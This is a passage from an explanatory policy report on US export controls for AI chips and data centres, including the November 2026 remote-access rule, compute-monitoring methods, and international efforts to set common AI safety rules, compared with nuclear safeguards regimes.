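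China seems not to have reached that point by 2026. Its leading lithography company was more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese firms in 2023, and Chinese factories have kept buying ASML's machines since then. Nvidia and AMD probably would not have asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese customers if Huawei could already meet that demand, though some of those requests may have been inflated. This evidence suggests that the controls have slowed China's production of advanced chips more than they have helped it replace foreign suppliers, but that could change if Chinese toolmakers learn to make good DUV machines.

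## Can exporters set the rules for data centres in other countries?

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, but a data centre in Malaysia can rent its chips to a company in Beijing without moving them. Since 2024 the United States has tried several ways of setting conditions for foreign data centres. It has considerable power to do so because most of them need chips made with American technology. It has more difficulty finding out who uses the chips, and relies on the companies that run the data centres and the governments that host them for that information.

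### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It took the same view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also held that no export took place if a foreign customer used a program on an American server but could not download it.

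These opinions left a large gap once the United States began restricting AI chips. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy the best chips, even for a subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from an independent data centre nearby. Until November 2026, data centres in South-East Asia could legally provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

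Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that it allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Outsiders can easily confuse renting out chips with smuggling them, because in both cases a company outside China places the order.

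For the supplier state, one advantage of renting access to chips rather than selling them is that the operator can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip in a warehouse in Shenzhen is hard to recover. But this depends on the operator being willing to cut the customer off, and on someone knowing who the customer is.

### Trusted operators and country tiers

As a first step, the bureau extended its validated end user programme to data centres in October 2024. The programme already let a few approved buyers in China and India import certain goods without a licence for each shipment. To qualify, a data centre operator had to disclose its customers, show that its site and networks were secure, and accept reporting duties and possible visits. Operators that qualified would get chips faster, which gave them a commercial reason to accept American rules.

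In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced models from malicious actors while giving "secure and responsible" foreign customers access to American technology. It divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Access to advanced chips |
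|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 H100 chips per country through 2027, with larger amounts for approved operators |
| Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | In practice, almost none |

A country in the middle group could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. The rule also split the validated end user programme in two, according to JD Supra. Companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could apply for "universal" status, which covered data centres in many places. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power in those trusted countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. Companies from the middle group could apply for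 "national" status, which covered one country at a time and allowed up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027.

The Diffusion Rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights, which anyone could already download.

The Diffusion Rule would have used America's lead in chips to impose conditions worldwide without a treaty. It failed partly because the middle group included countries that considered themselves allies, such as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Nuclear suppliers had also treated countries unequally, but requiring full-scope safeguards added little for treaty members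 that had already accepted them, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have imposed limits on countries that had never agreed to any.

For the next eighteen months operators worked under a rule that had not been repealed but was not in force. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance to clear up some of the confusion. It confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies still needed licences wherever they took delivery, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*, the same applied to a category of less powerful chips that the guidance did not mention.

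Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres could also keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the bureau did not define "bona fide operator". An operator with Chinese tenants therefore had to guess whether it qualified.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead of setting one rule for everyone. The largest deals were in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would run the data centres.

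According to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. They also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

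The United States negotiates these terms separately with each buyer, as it does nuclear cooperation agreements, and can ask more of one than of another. But nuclear agreements are published and go to Congress, while the governments released only an outline of the chip deals, so outsiders cannot tell how closely anyone checks G42's customers. The promise to invest in the United States has no obvious bearing on security, and neither does the US government's share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

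The Gulf states get their chips in stages, so the United States can hold back later shipments if it is unhappy with how they use the earlier ones. Unlike reactors, chips need no fuel from their supplier, but a data centre without new chips will fall behind within a few years.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, the United States released a rule on remote access to AI technology. It took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to align remote access with the controls on physical shipments. (An executive order now requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The rule has two main parts, one about a data centre's customers and the other about its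 location.

The first part applies anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. Officials judge applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial.

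"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. Three further provisions make the threshold harder to avoid, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

- **Linked sites.** Several data centres count as one if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over four connected buildings.
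- **Changes of use.** The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 chips for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent. It needs an American licence first, even if it bought the chips second-hand.
- **Mixed goods.** American export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product. That exception does not apply here, so the control still covers an American chip inside a foreign-made server.

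Data centres that already served such customers have until about 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because the bureau considers them less of a threat. This exemption is difficult to police because ByteDance, for example, could use the same rented chips to recommend videos or to train a language model, and a list of the data centre's customers would not show which.

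The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau says have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports must be monthly. The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so an American cloud company in Singapore can import chips without this licence but still needs permission to rent a large number of them to Alibaba.

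The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It restored the older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the one with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, the United States could not easily control chips made in Taiwan.

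The new rule is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which it replaced. It sets no national quotas and names five countries, whereas the Diffusion Rule had placed well over a hundred in its middle group. But all five were in that group, so for them the United States has partly brought back a system it had promised to scrap.

### How many chips does the threshold allow?

Nvidia's H100 carries out about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The number of H100s that reaches the threshold is therefore:

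12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The answer is the same for the newer H200, which has more memory but performs the same number of operations. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gives the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP that Chinese buyers may apply for. Nvidia's B200 is more powerful. At about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, it has a TPP of 36,000:

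12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

So 334 B200s are enough to pass the threshold, and they would fit in five of Nvidia's large server racks. As chips improve, the same limit will cover smaller and smaller installations unless the bureau raises it.

This limit is low by industry standards. The 20,000-chip American cluster that Sastry and colleagues described is about 26 times as large. A group of 760 H100s would draw just under one megawatt before cooling, so it could fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s. That cluster would have been almost three times the limit.

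However, the rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not how much it uses in total. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer with 750 H100s, just under the limit, could match that in about five months if it used them as efficiently. It could also rent 750 chips from each of several operators whose sites are not linked. The limit would still make it hard to train the largest models of 2026, and most Chinese companies would rather not spend five months on training that a rival can finish in two.

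### How the conditions compare with nuclear safeguards

The American rule and full-scope safeguards both try to control what happens to a technology after delivery. They do so in very different ways.

| | Full-scope safeguards | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | An agreement between the host state and the IAEA | An American regulation, with no need for the host's consent |
| What it covers | All the country's nuclear material and facilities | Advanced chips subject to American law, in two situations: large rentals to companies from embargoed countries, and shipments to five countries |
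| What parties declare | The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where | Licence applicants give details of customers and owners; exporters report shipments to exempt American companies |
| Who checks | International inspectors | Exporters and operators check their customers; American officials can visit if the host cooperates |
| What may follow a breach | The IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council | The United States can refuse licences, restrict imports, lower the country's export status or put companies on the Entity List |

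The rule is closer to the nuclear suppliers' guidelines of 1975, which covered what a country imported but not everything it owned. The rule would not cover a data centre full of chips made without American technology. Its provision on mixed goods resembles the British idea of "contamination", under which safeguards would spread to any plant that handled safeguarded material. Its provision on changes of use resembles the consent rights in American nuclear agreements.

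Nuclear inspectors can also check a declaration by measuring the uranium itself, but computing leaves no such material to measure. Once a job is finished, the main evidence of it is in the operator's own records, and an operator that wants to hide a customer can alter those records or enter the name of a shell company instead.

Physical visits can still expose some kinds of cheating. In 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. They found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that the bureau did its own check of Megaspeed's goods, documents and compliance in Singapore in June 2025. The company was still under investigation seventeen months later.

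Trade figures are a poor substitute for site visits because they can show who paid for a chip without giving much idea of where it is. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but companies there used only 1 percent of the chips. Most went to other countries without entering Singapore.

The penalties could be severe, but the United States alone decides on them. A state accused of breaking nuclear safeguards can put its case to the IAEA's 35-country board. Malaysia has no comparable body if the Commerce Department concludes that it tolerates evasion. Having a single government decide probably makes enforcement quicker, but it also makes it easier for the United States to punish one country for something it overlooks in another.

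### What operators and chips can report

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips. It rates each method as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" (research and development) or "speculative". The table gives the ratings for five monitoring methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | Rating |
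|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and technical records | How many chips a customer rents, for how long and with what connections | Currently deployable |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if someone tries to evade it |
| Customer identity checks | Who rents the chips and who owns that company | Near-term |
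| Power monitoring | The rough size of a data centre | Currently deployable for rough estimates; near-term for identifying AI |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D |

The November rule relies most on customer checks. A company can do these without new technology, but a customer it turns away can go to another company, and cloud companies have no common system for sharing information about customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which requires applicants to list remote users with ties to China and other named countries.

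Software can classify workloads well when customers aren't disguising them. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, many alarms will be false if training is rare. For example, if 50 of a data centre's 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when a customer disguises training as something else.

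Power use is harder to disguise. Training a language model called BLOOM drew a steady 150 kilowatts or so. Infrared cameras can find large undeclared data centres by their heat. But weather forecasting and drug research also use a lot of power, and no published study shows how often a monitor would mistake them for AI training.

A counter on the chip would provide better evidence than an operator's records. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner can interfere with them through the chip's built-in software. One alternative would place thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each able to stop it working when a licensed allowance ran out. Ten thousand circuits would need at most 400 million transistors, about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure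 to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. This would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and its failure would disable the whole system.

Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become common. If chipmakers had started in 2026, inspectors could not have relied on the chips before about 2032. By then China or others may be making advanced chips without counters. The ratings are based on published research, so companies may be further ahead than they have disclosed, although they have had little commercial reason to build such devices.

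Ansari argues that tampering with the hardware has to leave evidence but does not have to be impossible. IAEA safeguards work on the same principle.

A chip's location is easier to check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. According to Reuters, Nvidia had built such software by December 2025, but customers could choose whether to install it.

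Such a check might have shown that chips were missing from the racks in Indonesia, but it would not detect a data centre in Malaysia renting its chips to a Chinese company, because those chips would be where they were supposed to be.

### Objections from hosts, cloud companies and lawyers

Host governments object mainly to unequal treatment. Garekar describes a two-tier system in which Singaporean companies need licences for chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import without them, and warns that the rule could end the region's data centre boom. The bureau answers that the five countries carry a greater risk of diversion. That may justify checking shipments there more closely, but it does not fully explain why the owner's nationality should matter so much. American courts can more easily punish an American parent company, which is a reason to trust it more. The exemption also gives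 American companies an advantage over local competitors.

No host government that responded in the first days said it would resist. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for shipping American goods to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Malaysia was already checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips.

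Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against companies that used Singapore to get around them and would help American officials make checks. In practice Singapore applies its own laws, for instance against false statements about who will use a server. In return it wants "trusted access" to American chips for companies based there, and the two governments agreed on 17 November to work out practical arrangements. Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that American investigators did little to help with its own inquiry into server sales, despite repeated requests.

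For cloud companies, the main difficulty is finding out who owns their customers. Operators have to trace direct and indirect owners, and a Chinese parent may be several companies removed from the tenant that signs the lease. Operators with several connected sites may also have to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would leave some chips idle when demand shifts. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, noted that the rule was still interim. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the definition of linked sites.

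The lawyers' strongest complaint is about the rule's claims on the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". An operator that followed the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably say that the bureau had told it such services were outside the rules. The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension" of existing ones. That describes its purpose fairly, but it gives the bureau little basis for penalising companies that acted before the new control existed.

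Others object to how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put the rule into force before asking for comments. The bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan was unprecedented. The government had a reason to act quickly, because Chinese companies have stockpiled chips ahead of earlier controls and could have signed long leases during a comment period. But operators may face more uncertainty because the agency that must interpret the rule did not draft it.

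The rule also seems at odds with American chip sales to China, because it limits foreign data centres' ability to rent chips to some of the companies that the Commerce Department had approved to buy them. The two policies are consistent if officials use the licences to decide which Chinese companies get computing power and how much. They are harder to defend to a Malaysian operator that loses Alibaba as a tenant while Alibaba has a licence to buy chips for use in China. The operator has few good alternatives to Nvidia for now, but it will have less reason to comply if Chinese chipmakers can one day supply its data centre without asking about its customers.

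## How are states trying to set common safety rules for AI?

The American chip rules control who can use large amounts of computing power, but they do not cover how developers should test models or respond to accidents. Governments are working on these questions through technical standards, testing institutes, EU law, military declarations and summits. Of these, only EU law can lead to large fines. The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, have avoided most binding commitments.

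### What AI standards cover

ISO and the IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI by adopting a policy, naming the people responsible, assessing the risks and regularly reviewing the results. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Because the certificate concerns procedures, it does not show that any particular model is safe, and a company can hold one even if its models help people break into computers.

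European standards have more legal force. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, is writing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then prove that it complies.

The committee is writing its own quality management standard because the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations more freedom to set their own objectives. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

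As with other international standards, few governments have the specialists to influence these drafts. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends giving low- and middle-income countries more access to standards bodies, so that the standards suit their needs and have more legitimacy.

### Government testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing advanced models in 2023. Ten countries and the EU agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to form a network of such institutes (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). China was not among them. The British and American institutes also agreed to run at least one joint test of a publicly available model and to consider exchanging staff.

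The network has no authority over developers, but Belfield expects it to gain influence through shared methods. If several institutes agree on how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each uses that method in its own country, the method becomes a standard in practice. Companies have a reason to support this because they would rather not give a dozen governments the same information in different forms.

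States' agreement on a safety test is useful only if the test predicts danger. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and have not been reliably proven to work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The United States also wants to limit what other countries can require. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluates foreign models. Its job also includes guarding against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

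American officials had taken a similar position in the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a French and Canadian proposal. The first Trump administration insisted on terms of reference that kept the partnership from "developing high-level AI norms or policy", as Backovsky and Bryson recount in *Going Nuclear?* For at least three years, the partnership's steering committee took this to mean that its experts could not study AI governance in general. Bryson was one of those experts and is critical of how the partnership worked.

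### How the EU uses access to its market

European developers trail far behind American and Chinese ones, but the EU has a large and wealthy market. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model there, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

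Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The EU's data protection law has spread beyond Europe, affecting company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). AI rules might spread even more easily in one respect, because a developer usually trains one model for every market. A website can show Europeans different privacy settings, but a safety test done before a model's release also protects customers elsewhere.

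A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer some of its new models there, blaming unpredictable regulation. European companies may resist the rules too. The French developer Mistral lobbied for looser rules on general-purpose models, arguing that strict ones would hold back European companies (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*).

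The EU act excludes military systems, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it has much more influence over products than over a model that an American laboratory uses only internally or a Chinese laboratory builds for the armed forces. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national rules to work best for products. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, France loses little. But in a race for military advantage, a country that follows safety rules may fall behind one that does not.

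Governments seemed to be moving towards similar rules in 2024. Belfield described several rules that required more scrutiny of models above a computing threshold of around 10²⁶ operations. The American version was part of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, reported that many researchers considered the existing international efforts insufficient because advanced AI faced less oversight than other high-risk industries. One of those efforts, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, is binding but does not cover national defence.

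### Military AI and human control

By 2024 there were at least seven international initiatives on military AI, according to *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024). The United States launched the best known, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states agree, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

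The declaration is not legally binding, and the United States had to change little to follow it because its armed forces already had similar policies. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before other states joined.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the leading powers has declined with each one:

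- **The Hague, 2023.** The United States and China both supported a general call to action.
- **Seoul, 2024.** About sixty countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". The United States did, but China did not.
- **A Coruña, Spain, 2026.** Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on short statements between their leaders. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two years later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the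 talks mentioned this agreement.

The 2024 statement is easier to interpret because it concerns a single decision, whereas "involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target or that an officer approves a list of hundreds in a few minutes. Outsiders also cannot check either promise, because the software that would show how a weapon chooses its targets is among the things armed forces most want to hide.

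### The diplomacy of late 2026

Several governments and the UN Secretary-General proposed wider agreements in the autumn of 2026. China had made its own proposal in 2025.

| Initiative | Sponsor | Main content | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | Both take part |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | France | Outside testing, shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts | Neither signed |
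| Global framework, requested on 23 November 2026 | UN Secretary-General António Guterres | Management of AI risks, with independent oversight | Both belong to the UN, but there is no agreed text |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Britain | Human control, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | Both belong to the G20, but there is no agreed text |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed in July 2025 | China | Coordination of AI rules and help for developing countries | China offered to host it in Shanghai |

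The American and Chinese governments announced their incident channel after a summit in September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said in November that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. An incident channel is probably the most practical of these ideas because a warning protects the country that receives it and does the sender little harm beyond embarrassment, as with the early-warning treaty after Chernobyl.

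The Paris Call followed talks with about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of major AI companies. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, President Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and holding developers accountable. Six countries and ten companies signed the resulting text. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

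The text is a statement of intent. The signatories accept outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it was too weak. Governments also described it differently. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls it a "call", the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls it a "diplomatic statement", and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls it a "joint declaration". One advantage is that companies sign it alongside governments, so American developers can accept commitments that their own government has not.

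Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four principles. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, let independent experts check their work, and keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's help.

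Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Britain's strongest asset is its testing expertise, since it lacks America's control of chips and the EU's large market. But according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), its government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain is therefore asking other countries to accept rules that it has not yet imposed on its own companies. By contrast, the United States restricted its own companies first when it controlled chipmaking tools. The G20 also works by consensus, so either the United States or China could insist on weaker wording.

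Guterres asked for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China also prefers to work through the UN. Its proposals emphasise equal access to AI and help for developing countries, which fits its complaints about "undue restrictions" on trade in technology. The United States is much less willing to work through the UN. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to assert central control over AI.

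### A nuclear-style club

Researchers have designed stronger regimes, all of which borrow from older ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examined what happened when states broke such agreements. After Syria used chemical weapons, it lost some of its rights in the organisation that enforces the ban on them. The United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and suspended its participation in 2023. The United States could do little in response except withdraw its own cooperation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A design for AI therefore needs to address what happens when a leading state breaks the rules.

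Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a design they call NPT+, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few leading powers would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading further, and agree on norms for their own use of it. They would compensate countries that don't have it, for example by letting them use advanced models over the internet without receiving the weights.

The main argument for NPT+ is that leading states might accept it, because it protects their position and does not require them to admit inspectors to their own laboratories. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. Leading states can begin with export controls, which do not require the consent of the affected countries.

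The leading powers would also enforce the rules, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that these states may fail to do so. Governments like to arm friendly states and overlook those states' violations, and companies want to sell. The exceptions that the United States made for Pakistan and India support the warning.

The other countries would get much of the economic benefit of AI without the cost of developing it, but they would depend heavily on the leaders' goodwill. If a nuclear supplier stops deliveries, a country can keep its reactor running on the fuel it already has, whereas a company can cut off access to an online model immediately. This gives the leaders more influence than nuclear suppliers ever had, and everyone else a stronger reason to build their own models.

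Nothing in the design would stop a leader from breaking the norms of use. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States did ban germ weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention, but British analysts at the time thought these weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors revealed its programme. The United States likewise accepted limits on missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty while the defences worked badly, and left that treaty once they looked more promising.

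NPT+ would work best if the danger stopped growing at some point. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, another warhead added little, so they had less reason to race. The same could happen with AI if developers learn to build safe systems that are good enough for most purposes. If a more powerful and riskier system is always worth having, limiting the race to a few countries reduces the number of risky attempts but does not end them.

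The spread of open-weight models is a more immediate difficulty, because a club cannot keep a technology to itself if companies in a member country publish it. The United States and China would first have to agree on which models their developers may not release, but both governments currently see open models as a way to win customers abroad.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to write safety rules and check that countries follow them. Members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the rules by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

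The agreement would develop in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and companies report every sale to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta might be enough to start.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
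4. Members make exports depend on the buyer's country following the safety rules.

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could enforce this together because they control the chip supply chain. It would affect few other products, since the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A country also could not easily stockpile chips and then leave, because newer chips would soon make the stockpile obsolete.

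Belfield's plan would give importing countries a clear way to earn access. Malaysia, for example, could qualify by properly supervising its data centres and AI developers, whereas the American rule of November 2026 treats it as a diversion risk whatever safety laws it passes. The agency would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield admits that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates may still resent the conditions.

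Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, but argues that the plan would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips. That offer has since become less valuable, because in 2026 the United States licensed chip sales to China without setting any rules on how the buyers train their models.

There is no good way to enforce the agreement if the United States breaks the rules. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies, but both rely on American technology and military support. An independent agency could still make a violation public. Backovsky and Bryson point out that in 2003 the head of the IAEA contradicted the American government by telling the Security Council that the agency's inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but the United States still invaded.

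The plan also depends on the most advanced models continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield says it would be much less useful if better algorithms changed that, or if developers could easily spread training across many sites. Belfield also thinks AI institutions may take years or decades to build. The IAEA did not have its model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened. Ansari notes that the pace of AI puts pressure on governments to build institutions faster than that.

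### Certifying countries and limiting trade

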